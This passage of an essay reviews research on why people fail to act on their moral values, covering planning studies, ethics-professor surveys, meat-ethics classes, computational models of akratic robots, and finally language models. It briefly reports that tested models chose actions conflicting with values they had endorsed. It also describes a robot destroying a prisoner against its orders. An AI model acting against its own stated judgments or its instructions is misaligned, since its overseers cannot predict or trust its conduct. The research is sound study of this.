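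Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). People who planned when, where and how they would act were more successful than people who only had the goal, by *d* = 0.65. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than about 74% of the comparison group. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran collected, strengthening people's intentions by about the same amount (*d* = 0.66) changed their behaviour by only *d* = 0.36. The figures come from different studies with different goals, but they suggest that many people who don't do what they intend already have a strong enough intention.

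A 2024 meta-analysis of 642 tests found that planning had an effect of between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was a thought, a feeling or an action. Plans helped more when they really had an if–then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. A plan apparently can't replace caring about the goal, so we would expect it to do little for someone who only professes a value. If plans turned out to prevent moral failures, that would be evidence that people who had failed without a plan did hold their values.

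Few of the tests concern moral conduct. *Weakness of the will* (2014) includes helping others and judging people in a more egalitarian way among the goals that plans have served, but most of the research is about goals such as staying healthy and studying. Someone who plans to exercise will herself benefit from exercising, whereas Nora stands to lose a respected man's good opinion.

She would also have needed to anticipate the situation. The plan "If somebody asks me to lure people into danger, I will refuse" would not have helped if she did not recognise that the researcher was asking her to do this. "If somebody asks me to leave out a risk, I will ask who might get hurt" would have worked better, but only a person who already knows how she tends to go wrong would think of that plan.

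### Recalling the Ten Commandments

In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that a moral reminder reduces cheating. Participants solved number puzzles for money and reported their own scores, which some of them could exaggerate. Half first tried to recall the Ten Commandments, and the others tried to recall ten books they had read in high school. Among those who could cheat, the Commandments group claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles (*d* = 0.48). Mazar and her co-authors argued that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, and that the reminder lowers that limit.

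The result became one of the most cited in research on deception, but it failed to replicate. *Registered replication report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) combined 19 repetitions of the experiment, with 4,674 participants in total. People who had recalled the Commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles on average than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. If the reminder reduces cheating at all, it does so by less than a tenth of a puzzle on average.

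An average can hide an effect on a few people. In Verplanken and Holland's experiments, priming worked only on people whose environmental values were central to them, and perhaps the Commandments affect only people for whom honesty is central. If those people were a quarter of the participants and the reminder did nothing for anyone else, an average reduction of 0.09 puzzles would mean a reduction of 0.36 for that quarter. That is still only a quarter of the effect that Mazar and her co-authors reported for the whole group.

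The replication is evidence against the simple idea that people behave well once they are made to think about morality. We learn less from it about people who fail to notice that a value applies, because a man who is about to add two puzzles to his score for money hardly needs to be told that honesty is relevant. A fairer test would use a situation whose moral side is easy to miss, like Nora's invitation, and a reminder that points to it. We would also expect the Commandments reminder to fail if the man's will is weak or if he never cared much about honesty, so its failure can't help us choose between those two explanations. Batson's mirror, which reminded people of themselves rather than of a moral code, has also had mixed results.

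### Ethics professors

People who think about morality for a living should be good at seeing where their values apply. To find out whether they also act on them, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 573 professors at universities in five American states. The professors first rated how good or bad various acts are. Then they reported what they did themselves. For meat, which here means only the meat of mammals, the answers were:

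| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors in other fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated regularly eating meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average meals with meat per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Ate no meat at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to think that eating meat is bad, but nearly as likely to have eaten it the evening before. The bottom two rows are more favorable to ethicists, but people can understate their weekly habits more easily than what they ate last night, and some respondents apparently did. Among those who claimed to eat meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal. The figure should have been about 14% even if they ate all their meat in the evening.

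In the survey, at least a third of the ethicists (60% minus 27%) thought it bad to eat meat regularly but still ate some, although a few of them may not have eaten it regularly. Across all the groups, people's moral views were connected with what they ate. Of those who rated eating meat as bad, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 47% of everyone else.

On other subjects the connection was weaker. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent the professors three emails that seemed to come from students. Those who thought it bad to ignore such emails answered 63% of them, and the rest answered 61%. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email, only 31% answered all three, though some said later that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they knew. Ethicists also set a higher standard than the other professors for how much a typical professor should give to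 charity. But among those who gave anything, ethicists reported giving 3.7% of their income, compared with 3.6% for professors outside philosophy.

Ethicists' charitable giving is some evidence against the view that moral reflection mainly supplies excuses. If ethicists used their skills to justify whatever they were going to do anyway, their opinions should match their conduct unusually well. But the correlation between what they said a professor should give and what they gave was 0.33, the lowest of the three groups studied, compared with 0.62 for professors outside philosophy. Ethicists were the most consistent group on voting, though, so the evidence is mixed. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust sum up their research by saying that ethicists behave, on average, indistinguishably from other professors.

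Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner put much the same questions to 417 professors in German-speaking countries in 2019. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, but this time they both disapproved of meat more and reported eating less of it. Their disapproval may not be why they ate less. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) reports a Chinese survey in which only five of the 368 professors who replied thought it bad to eat meat regularly. The ethicists still reported an average of 5.2 meat meals a week, compared with 6.6 for professors outside philosophy. Hardly any of them can have been acting on a judgment that meat is wrong, so other differences between the groups must matter. One may be who chose to answer, since only 8% of the professors replied and ethicists were about three times as likely to do so as the others.

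People who choose to study ethics may already differ from others, so these results don't show how reflection affects a given person. Ethicists might have behaved worse had they not studied ethics. Still, the results make it hard to believe that better reasoning alone closes the gap. They fit the view that a person can master the arguments for a value without making it part of herself, although we might have expected thirty years of writing about morality to instill it at least partly.

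### A class about meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, they assigned about half of the discussion groups to cover the ethics of eating meat and the others to cover charitable giving. Students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat cannot justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short video that included footage from factory farms.

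Two of the researchers, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, whose books have persuaded many people to give up meat, expected the students to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel, with the professors in mind, expected no detectable change. They then obtained campus food receipts for 495 students, who did not know that anyone would look at their purchases. Contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, the share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat. It stayed at 52% among those who had discussed charity.

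Only one student appeared to have become a vegetarian after the class, so the drop came from many people eating a little less meat. A second measure showed no effect. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and 10% of those who used it chose a vegetarian meal, whichever topic they had discussed. But two thirds of the vouchers went unused, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

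The assignment was also only roughly random. Students signed up for discussion groups without knowing the topics, but the researchers could not fully control enrolment. The instructors chose which topic to teach, and everyone who taught the meat groups was a vegetarian. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer therefore repeated the study with instructors of varied diets (*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 2023). Meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, and it fell about as much under instructors who ate meat. It did not fall in a comparison group of students outside the courses. Only 113 of the students in the courses had usable receipts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

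The obvious interpretation is that the class changed students' minds and they acted accordingly. Their minds did change: before the class 37% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and afterwards 54% did. But opinion was only loosely connected with what students bought. After the class, meat made up 35% of the larger purchases by students who thought it unethical and 50% of those by students who did not. Suppose that their opinions caused this whole difference of 15 percentage points. Changing the minds of 17% of the students should then have reduced meat purchases by

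0.17 × 15 ≈ 2.6 percentage points.

The actual drop was about 9 points. The calculation is rough, because opinions come in degrees and the receipts cover only some of the students, but it suggests that most of the drop did not come from students newly deciding that eating meat is wrong. Some may have already thought so and now remembered it at the counter. Others may have found meat less appetising, or realised that their classmates had doubts about it too. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors suggest that some students might have made something like an if–then plan, such as choosing the vegetarian dish at lunch the next day.

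Half of the groups in the later study watched the video in class. Meat fell from 51% to 37% of their larger purchases, but only from 50% to 47% of the other students'. Yet the video did not change viewers' opinions. If it changed what students did without changing what they thought was right, they had probably lacked attention or feeling rather than a moral judgment. I would not put much weight on this, because when the analysis adjusted for repeat purchases by the same student, the odds of buying meat were 32% lower with the video and 23% lower without it, a small difference.

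One likely reason the class worked when the Ten Commandments did not is that it told students exactly which act their concern for suffering applied to, and they faced that choice nearly every day. This fits the proposal by Ponizovskiy and colleagues that a value motivates an act only through a belief that links the two. The students also didn't know that researchers would see their receipts, so they weren't trying to impress the researchers. This counts against the view that people act on moral values mainly to look good, although the students might have been trying to impress their friends at lunch.

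How long the effect lasts is less clear. In the 2020 study it showed no sign of fading over several weeks. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Andrew Jalil and others with 215 students in ten economics classes. Half of the classes learned about the effects of meat on the climate and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet, and the other half learned about economic inequality. Among students in the first group, meat meals fell from 58% to 54% of purchases but were back to about their old level by the end of the academic year. The other students' purchases hardly changed. Studies that measure a single choice can find much larger effects. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025) reports that 73% of British students who watched an environmental video chose a meal without meat, compared with 29% of those who watched a different video. If a value has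 to become part of a person before she reliably acts on it, one class or one video is evidently not enough to make that happen.

### Defaults and company

Situationists would change people's surroundings rather than their values. One of the best tests of this approach is a German experiment, published by Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz in 2015, with 41,952 households that visited an energy supplier's website. Some visitors had to tick a box to get green electricity, which cost slightly more. For others the box was already ticked, and they had to untick it to avoid the extra cost. Among those who bought a contract, about 7% chose green electricity in the first group and about 69% in the second.

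For groups of equal size, that difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. This is larger than the effects in the famous experiments that Funder and Ozer converted to the same scale, including Milgram's, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.42.

Ebeling and Lotz also had a rough measure of values, the Green Party's share of the vote in each county. Where that share was higher, more customers chose green electricity, but only when they had to tick the box themselves. When the box was already ticked, the Green vote no longer predicted what people bought. Values seem to have mattered when acting on them took some initiative, but most people whose values favoured green electricity presumably did not take that initiative.

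We can't tell from the experiment what had been stopping them. A customer who leaves the box unticked may not have noticed it, may have meant to come back to it, or may think the normal tariff is the sensible choice. A follow-up study by Ebeling and Lotz suggested that people were generally aware of the choice, which makes oversight less likely. A default also can't make anyone virtuous. It supplies green electricity both to people who care about the climate and to people who don't, and only the first group had been failing to act on a value.

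Other people may have an even stronger influence than defaults. Wowra (2024) analysed 1,128 meals eaten by 168 people. The odds that a person ate meat were about 65 times higher when everyone else at the table was eating it than when nobody was. For someone who eats meat at 20% of meals when nobody else does, that would mean 94% of meals when everybody does. This must greatly overstate the influence of company, since families often cook one dish for everyone and vegetarians tend to eat with other vegetarians. Hunger made no detectable difference, which doesn't fit the idea that appetite overwhelms people's judgment. But Wowra studied meat-eating in general, not only among people who think it wrong.

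Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer found a clearer case by accident. At the end of each discussion in their later study, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. All had read the same article, but the share who pledged ranged from 1 in 19 in one group to 11 in 14 in another, far more variation than chance would produce. One instructor reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, and that others seemed to follow. About three quarters of the students who later said they had pledged also said they had kept the pledge. A student who pledges because a classmate stood up may still be sincere, and may be acting for the first time on a concern they have held for years.

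### What would tell the explanations apart

Judged by effect size, these results support situationism most. The meat classes support the idea that people fail to connect their values with particular acts, but its proponents can no longer expect a general reminder to be enough. The results on if–then plans are good evidence that people often fail to carry out their intentions, but they are only indirect evidence about moral failure and don't distinguish a weak will from a poor memory. The secret receipts count against the claim that people never held the values they profess, though a sceptic can point out that many students went on buying meat they called unethical.

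None of these trials singled out people who thought an act was wrong and did it anyway, even though the five explanations are about those people's behaviour. A better experiment would start with students who say in private that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, but whose receipts show that they buy it. The researchers would interview them about how they see themselves, wait a few weeks, and then randomly divide them into five groups.

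| Group | What the students get | Works best if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | They decide: "If I feel like having the burger, I will order the vegetarian dish" | They know what is right at the counter but give in |
| Note | A message on their own phone at mealtimes says where the meat comes from | They don't think of it at the counter |
| Default | The canteen serves the vegetarian dish unless they ask for meat | Their surroundings decide for them |
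| Audience | They know that classmates will see their receipts | They mainly want to look good |
| Comparison | Nothing | |

The plan also reminds students of their value, so it should work at least as well as the note. If it works no better, most students were probably just not thinking about the value. If it works much better, they also needed help resisting temptation. The default should also be tried on students who see nothing wrong with meat. If they ask for meat no more often than students who think it wrong, values make little difference when the default meal is meatless. If a value must become part of who a person is before they act on it, the treatments should work mainly for students who brought up animals unprompted in the interview, and those students should keep eating less meat after the messages stop and the old menu returns.

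As in the proposed test of moral identity, the researchers would need nearly 400 students in each group if they recorded only one purchase per student. Following each student over many meals would reduce that number and show whether the same student forgets on Monday and gives in on Friday. If so, no single explanation would account for even one student's failures.

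## How computational models of virtue represent the gap

Programmers who model virtue have to specify how values affect action, so they can't leave the cause of the gap open as psychologists can. In some models, the values alone determine what the program does, so it can't fail to act on them. In others, something besides the values also affects the choice, so the program can hold a value and fail to act on it. People who build models without a gap usually want a machine that behaves well, and they have little reason to give it human weaknesses.

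### Virtues as minimum levels

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Virtue ethics in autonomous agents*, define a virtue as a set of minimum levels. In their model, each option open to a device promotes each value to some extent, and a virtue specifies how far an acceptable option must promote certain values. If *v*(*x*) is the extent to which option *x* promotes value *v*, and *m* is the minimum for that value, then *x* satisfies the virtue only if

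*v*(*x*) ≥ *m*

for every value the virtue covers. The device rules out any option that falls below any minimum. From the rest it picks the option with the best overall mix of values, as long as that is better than leaving things as they are.

In an earlier model by Trevor Bench-Capon, a virtue is a ranking of values. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek see a weakness in this model because it sets no minimum levels for those values, so a large gain in one could make up for a serious loss in another.

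We invented the scores used here to run Nora's choice through the model. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek leave open how to compare mixes of values, so the example adds the scores up.

| Option | Safety of others | Loyalty to the researcher | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write the invitation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Refuse | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Report the researcher | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

If the program used only the total score, it would write the invitation. If a virtue requires a score of at least 0.5 for the safety of others, the program rules out writing and refuses. Raising the loyalty score for writing makes no difference, because the program rules out writing before adding up its scores.

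We can make the program write the invitation only by changing its values or its assessment of the situation. If it scores the invitation at 0.6 for safety, it models someone who has missed the danger, as in the second explanation. If we lower the minimum for safety to 0.1, it models someone who never cared much about safety, as in the fourth. If we add a virtue that requires 0.5 for loyalty, no option passes, and the rule gives no answer. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek leave that case open, though they mention that one could add a rule for choosing the lesser evil. A program that wrote the invitation under that rule would model someone sacrificing one value to another, a little like Heinz. No setting makes the program choose to write when it scores writing below its own minimum and has an acceptable alternative.

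Zurek and Stachura-Zurek want people to be able to predict a device's moral choices before it acts. They think the main difficulty is getting a device to evaluate its options, such as working out that a cheerful invitation should score 0.2 for safety rather than 0.6.

### Agents that learn their virtues

*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) describes simulated agents that learn their virtues, whereas Zurek and Stachura-Zurek's device gets its virtues from its designers. In a tragedy of the commons, everyone does worse because each looks after only their own interests. Stenseke's agents live on an island with no food and cross bridges to four other islands, only one of which has food at any time. At each crossing they have a 10% chance of falling into the water, where they drown unless another agent rescues them. They can also starve.

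Each agent has a value from −1 to +1 for each of three virtues: honesty, generosity and courage. An agent with honesty above 0 tells others where the food is if it knows, and one with honesty below 0 lies. An agent with generosity above 0 shares its food with agents who beg. An agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the strength of the current, which varies at random between −1 and +1.

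The numbers for each virtue start out random. After an agent responds to another, the program checks whether the response brought the responding agent closer to its goal and adjusts the relevant virtue. Stenseke compared several goals by running populations of 100 agents for 1,000 cycles. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same goal. New agents replaced those that died, and usually started with the average of two other agents' virtues. The table shows Stenseke's death rates converted to deaths per cycle, averaged over ten runs.

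| Goal | Deaths per cycle | Deaths per cycle with copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (no learning) | 12.3 | |
| The agent's own survival | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| Praise from other agents | 11.1 | 11.4 |
| A mix of selfish and selfless aims | 9.2 | 9.0 |

Agents whose only goal was their own survival died most often, because other agents did not rescue or feed them. Agents whose goal was praise did only slightly better than those that learned nothing. Stenseke attributes this partly to reckless self-sacrifice.

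In the simulation, a rescue attempted in a current of *s* fails with probability (1 + *s*)/2, and then both agents drown. An attempt therefore loses 2 × (1 + *s*)/2 = 1 + *s* lives on average, while leaving the fallen agent to drown loses one. Attempting a rescue saves lives only when *s* is below 0, so the best level of courage for the group is 0, halfway between cowardice and recklessness. A reckless agent, with courage of +1, attempts every rescue and, averaged over all currents, loses as many lives as one that never tries.

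These agents have no gap either. An agent's courage is the number that determines which rescues it attempts, and the program contains no separate judgment that the agent ought to attempt more. The closest thing to a gap occurs early in an agent's life, when an agent that seeks praise may lie and draw blame until its honesty rises above 0. This resembles the fifth explanation, in which a person has a value before it becomes part of her, but the agent never judges that lying is wrong. Stenseke also tied each kind of situation to one virtue, so the virtues never conflict, whereas Nora has to choose between people she will never meet and a man she admires.

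### What a program needs to act against its judgment

In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues (2014) asked whether a robot could act against its own judgment. They worried that military robots might take revenge on prisoners. They held that only persons can have real akrasia, because it requires consciousness, but that a badly designed robot could have a purely "intellectual" version.

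They list eight conditions for an akratic act, which Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, reproduce. Applied to Nora, they are:

1. She believes that she ought to refuse.
2. She wants to write the invitation.
3. If she writes it, she doesn't refuse.
4. She knows this.
5. When she writes it, her desire overrides her belief that she ought to refuse.
6. She writes it.
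7. She writes it because of that desire.
8. At some later time, she believes that she should have refused.

The threshold program can meet the first four conditions. We could say it "wants" to write, since writing has the highest total, and "believes" it ought to refuse, since writing falls below a minimum. It can't meet the fifth condition, because nothing in it can override a minimum.

Bringsjord and colleagues also translate the conditions into formal logic. For the seventh, they require that the act follow logically from the robot's stored information when the desire is included, but not when it is removed. This excludes cases where a robot has a forbidden desire but does the forbidden thing for another reason.

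Bringsjord and colleagues give the example of a small humanoid robot named Robert, who has orders to detain enemy robots without harming them. Enemy robots have injured him before. He catches one, proves that he ought not to destroy it, and destroys it anyway. Robert's makers had given him a self-defence module, which caused no trouble by itself, and later added a module for handling prisoners. The akratic act results from how the two modules interact. They would prevent such acts with an ethical layer in the robot's operating system.

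The fifth condition is the most important and the least explained. In the formal version, "overrides" means roughly that the robot intends the forbidden act and doesn't intend the required one. This describes the failure precisely but doesn't explain why the desire overrides on some occasions and not others. Davidson's critics made a similar complaint about his account. The eighth condition is debatable because it implies that someone who dies before regretting an act can't have been akratic. Thero (2024), one of the paper's four authors, later described regret only as a condition one might add.

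### A robot with a weak will

*The Anatomy of moral agency* (Crook and Corneli, 2021) describes VirtuosA, a robot design in which one part of the robot can override another. The design follows the Christian philosopher Dallas Willard, who divided the self into will, thought, feeling, body, social context and soul. An executive centre represents the robot's values and shares a working memory with several other components, including a habit centre, an emotion centre and a reward centre.

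Components add goals and actions to this memory. Each item's activation depends on the weight of the component that added it, and fades unless a component keeps the robot's attention on the item. When no component does this, attention goes to the most active item. Crook and Corneli call a robot "weak willed" if its executive centre has a low weight, because it then has to work hard to keep attention on virtuous goals.

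In their example, a robot on a building site earns rewards for delivering supplies. It learns to earn them faster by ramming a second robot and taking its load, and this "mugging" becomes a habit. Then a mentor robot, to which the first has become attached, repairs the victim and gives it supplies. The first robot watches and begins to copy the mentor. The old habit still dominates its behaviour for a while, so the robot has a better goal in memory than the one it acts on.

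A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the habit centre proposes mugging with an activation of 0.8, which halves every cycle, while the executive centre proposes repairing the other robot with an activation of 0.3 and adds another 0.3 each cycle that it holds attention. If the robot acts immediately, it mugs. If it waits one cycle, repairing leads by 0.6 to 0.4. If the executive centre instead starts at 0.1 and adds only 0.1 per cycle, repairing is still behind after one cycle, at 0.2 to 0.4, and leads only after two, at 0.3 to 0.2. A weaker executive centre can therefore still prevail if the robot waits longer, provided that the habit centre doesn't keep renewing its proposal.

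VirtuosA therefore allows a gap, although its purpose is to train good habits until the gap disappears. Over long periods, the robot gives more weight to the components whose proposals it acts on most often, so giving in to a habit makes it harder to resist next time. But the robot learns kindness by copying a mentor it is attached to, and it would learn cruelty from a cruel mentor in the same way. Nora similarly got into trouble by trusting a man she admired. Crook and Corneli suggest techniques for building each component but do not report building the robot.

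### Barnard's two central subsystems

Watts is trying to model human virtue, so he wants a model that can fail as people do. He bases it on Interacting Cognitive Subsystems (ICS), a cognitive architecture developed by the psychologist Philip Barnard. A cognitive architecture specifies the parts of a mind and how they exchange information, precisely enough for someone to program it. Barnard's has nine parts:

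| Subsystems | What they handle |
| --- | --- |
| Visual, auditory and body-state | Input from the senses |
| Articulatory and limb | Speech and movement |
| Two intermediate subsystems | One connects hearing with speech and supports inner speech, and the other connects sight with movement and supports mental images |
| Propositional | Conceptual thought, often in words |
| Implicational | An intuitive, bodily and emotional sense of a situation as a whole |

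No subsystem is in charge of the others. Each works in its own code, and much of the mind's work is recoding information as it passes between them. The two central subsystems, the implicational and the propositional, are in the bottom rows. Watts thinks that the implicational subsystem developed from the central cognition of our primate ancestors, and that only humans also have the propositional one.

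John Teasdale and Barnard used the architecture in the 1990s to explain a common experience in depression. A patient may agree that she isn't worthless, and give good reasons, but still feel worthless. In ICS, the two central subsystems hold different meanings, and correcting one doesn't automatically correct the other.

Watts proposes that the gap between values and behaviour has the same structure. Behaviour can start from either central subsystem, and neither can produce virtue reliably by itself. We can use the conceptual subsystem to make a moral commitment, but the commitment may change nothing, as with New Year's resolutions. This subsystem can also lead us to believe that we are better than we are. The intuitive subsystem takes over when we are stressed, tired or short of time. A soldier in battle can't stop to work out what courage requires, so he won't act on his principles if his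 intuitive responses don't support them. On this account, people act consistently on their values only if the two subsystems work together.

In Nora's case, the researcher's words might reach her propositional subsystem, which works out that he is asking her to hide a danger and that she should refuse. At the same time, his voice, his suit and her quickened pulse might reach her implicational subsystem, which produces a sense that an important man is counting on her. She can answer him from either subsystem, and her yes would come from the implicational one.

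Watts also describes how the two could come to agree. To educate their conscience, people first make a conceptual commitment, which then has to transfer to the intuitive subsystem through a long series of particular events. He thinks they can help this transfer by honestly observing how virtuous they are being, which he compares to mindfulness. Studies with ICS have distinguished a "look" from a quicker "glance", and Watts suggests that conceptual monitoring works by looking and intuitive monitoring by glancing. On this account, Nora would be glancing if she noticed a slight unease the next time someone asked her to leave something out.

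The proposal fits the vegetarian of twenty years who no longer wants a sausage, and it explains why one persuasive class changes people only a little. It fits the Amsterdam students less well, because conceptual thought should have been able to influence what they did during their time alone. Agreement between the subsystems also doesn't guarantee goodness, since Huckleberry Finn did right only because his feelings conflicted with his principles.

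The main weakness is that Watts doesn't say which subsystem prevails when they conflict, except that stress and haste favour the intuitive one. A program would need an exact rule for this. Watts hasn't implemented his proposal, which he describes as very preliminary, and researchers have implemented only parts of ICS.

### Haas's rule for who decides

The philosopher Julia Haas does propose such a rule, in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*. She draws on reinforcement learning research, which studies how people, animals and machines learn from rewards. On her account, the mind has at least three decision systems. A hardwired system automatically approaches pleasant things and avoids unpleasant ones. A habitual system stores how well each act has worked in each kind of situation. A deliberative system simulates the options and what would follow from each.

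Each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its own evaluation is. The system with the highest estimated accuracy takes control, even if another system assigns a higher value to a different option. Haas assumes our judgments come from the deliberative system, so a person can judge one act to be better and do another whenever one of the other two systems is in control.

Suppose Nora has written dozens of texts for people she respects, and they have nearly always been grateful. When the researcher asks for an invitation, her deliberative system assigns a value of 0.8 to refusing and 0.2 to writing, with an estimated accuracy of 0.6. Her habitual system assigns 0.7 to writing and 0.4 to refusing, with an estimated accuracy of 0.75. (The numbers are invented.) The habitual system takes control because its estimated accuracy is higher, so Nora writes, even though refusing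 had the highest value. Haas thinks this kind of weakness typically occurs when one important thing has changed in an otherwise familiar situation, which in Nora's case would be the danger to the readers.

Haas explains Austin's ice cream differently. Austin starts to think through what will happen if he takes the second segment and if he doesn't, but the ice cream is so appealing that the hardwired system cuts off the second line of thought. He can still see what is wrong with taking it, but he has no other option in mind, so he takes it. He can do this without hurrying. If he is no longer considering leaving the ice cream, it is less clear that he still judges that he should.

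Because Haas separates control from value, her account can represent someone ordering dessert while she judges that she shouldn't. The philosopher Heinzelmann points out that models like George Ainslie's discounting formula can't represent this, because they treat value, preference and choice as the same by definition. They also have trouble explaining a child who waits for a second marshmallow and then gives up. In these models, the second marshmallow should become more attractive as it gets nearer, so a child who was willing to start waiting should be willing to finish.

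Haas's account holds only if the three systems exist as she describes them. The psychologist Agnes Moors doubts that habits explain much human behaviour and cites five experiments that failed to produce habits in people. She thinks weakness of will is usually a conflict between two goals, such as staying healthy and relieving stress. If Moors is right, Nora wrote the invitation because she wanted the researcher's approval, and the habitual system is not needed to explain it. The philosopher Zina Ward writes that a theory which divides the mind is "only as solid as the partitions it relies on". Watts's proposal is open to the same objection.

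### Nora's choice with two sets of scores

A model with two central systems can produce Nora's failure without changing her values. Suppose her conceptual system rates the options by her moral values, while her intuitive system rates them by how they feel with the researcher in front of her. This invented example is much simpler than ICS, whose subsystems exchange information in different codes and don't add up scores.

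| Option | Conceptual score | Intuitive score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write the invitation | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Refuse | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Report the researcher | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Let *k* be the weight of the conceptual scores, between 0 and 1. The intuitive scores get the remaining weight, 1 − *k*. Each option's total is then

*k* × conceptual score + (1 − *k*) × intuitive score,

which gives 0.9 − 0.7*k* for writing, 0.3 + 0.5*k* for refusing and 0.1 + 0.8*k* for reporting. Nora does whatever has the highest total. Writing and refusing are equal at *k* = 0.5, and refusing and reporting are equal at *k* = 2/3, or about 0.67. She therefore writes the invitation if *k* is below 0.5, refuses if it is between 0.5 and 0.67, and reports the researcher if it is higher.

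| *k* | Write | Refuse | Report | What Nora does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.34 | Writes |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Refuses |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.74 | Reports |

Her conceptual scores are the same in every row and favour reporting. She falls short of her values even in the middle row, where an observer would probably admire her for refusing. An observer who knew only her actions might conclude that three women with different values had faced the same request.

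The situation can also change what she does while *k* stays the same. Suppose a stranger makes the request by email, and her intuitive scores become 0.4 for writing, 0.5 for refusing and 0.3 for reporting. With *k* = 0.3, writing now gets 0.34 and refusing 0.59, so she refuses. Repeating this for many situations would give an if–then profile of when she lives up to her values.

The example also shows two ways she could improve. If she raises *k* from 0.3 to 0.6, she refuses even though writing the invitation still feels much better. This is Aristotle's self-control. If years of practice change her intuitive scores in the researcher's office to 0.3 for writing, 0.7 for refusing and 0.5 for reporting, she never writes the invitation, whatever *k* is. This is closer to virtue, and to what Watts means by transferring a commitment to the intuitive subsystem.

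### A weight that fits everything

One objection is that *k* can explain any choice Nora makes. If she writes the invitation, we can say *k* was below 0.5, and if she reports the researcher, we can say it was above 0.67. A model that can fit every result after the fact predicts nothing, and saying that *k* was low then only restates that she didn't act on her values. The problem gets worse if we can also adjust the intuitive scores to fit her choice. Explanations that cite "poor coordination" can be circular in the same way.

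To answer the objection, researchers would have to measure both sets of scores, and the weight, before people choose. The conceptual scores are the easiest to measure, because people could rate the options privately and calmly some weeks earlier, among many unrelated questions. For the intuitive scores, researchers could use very fast ratings or bodily responses to each option, but such measures don't have a good record, as the research on moral identity showed.

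Researchers would have to estimate the weight on conceptual thought from the same person's other choices. They could also try to lower it, for instance by keeping people's minds busy, but they would need the intuitive scores to predict the effect. A low weight makes people behave worse only if their intuitive response is the worse one. The Chinese students who had to remember a difficult string cheated less.

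The model would also have to do better than a simpler model in which people always try to act on their values but make random mistakes. If there are two systems, the mistakes should lean towards whatever the person's intuitive scores favour, whereas random mistakes would have no consistent direction.

Even good measurements wouldn't settle which scores represent Nora's values. The example assumes that the conceptual scores do. Someone who thinks conduct shows what people value would say that the totals represent her real values and the conceptual scores represent only what she professes. To decide between these views, we would still need to look for guilt, repair and the other signs that a person holds a value.

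But with the measurements, the model could turn out to be wrong. Suppose Nora's scores are as given and her choices in ten unrelated cases put her *k* at 0.3. The model then predicts that she will write the invitation in the researcher's office and refuse the stranger's emailed request. If she does the reverse, no value of *k* will make the model fit her choices, because in the email case refusing has a higher total than writing at every value of *k*.

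## The same gap in language models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People disagree about whether such a program can hold values, but researchers can still measure a gap between its judgments and its choices. They ask the model which of several options is right, separately put it in the position of whoever has to choose, and count how often the two answers conflict. Because they compare the model's choices with its own judgments, they don't have to decide which option is really right.

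Comparing moral judgment with action is easier in models than in people, who may feel bound by what they have just said they would do. A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless someone gives it a record, so the same model can judge in one conversation and act in another without either answer affecting the other. Researchers can also repeat a choice dozens of times, or remove the temptation from a story and leave the rest unchanged.

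### General values and chosen actions

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared general values with particular actions, much as questionnaire studies do with people. They took 56 values from Schwartz's theory, such as honesty, equality and social power, and placed each in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or work in India. They prompted seven models to state agreement or disagreement with each value in each setting and, separately, to choose between two descriptions of conduct, one written to express the value and one to reject it. The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs, depending on the model. GPT-4o was the most consistent and GPT-3.5-turbo the least.

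When Claude Sonnet 4's stated values and chosen actions conflicted, it had usually endorsed a value and then picked an action that went against it (903 of 1,106 cases). GPT-3.5-turbo nearly always did the reverse, rejecting a value and then picking an action that supported it (1,385 of 1,421).

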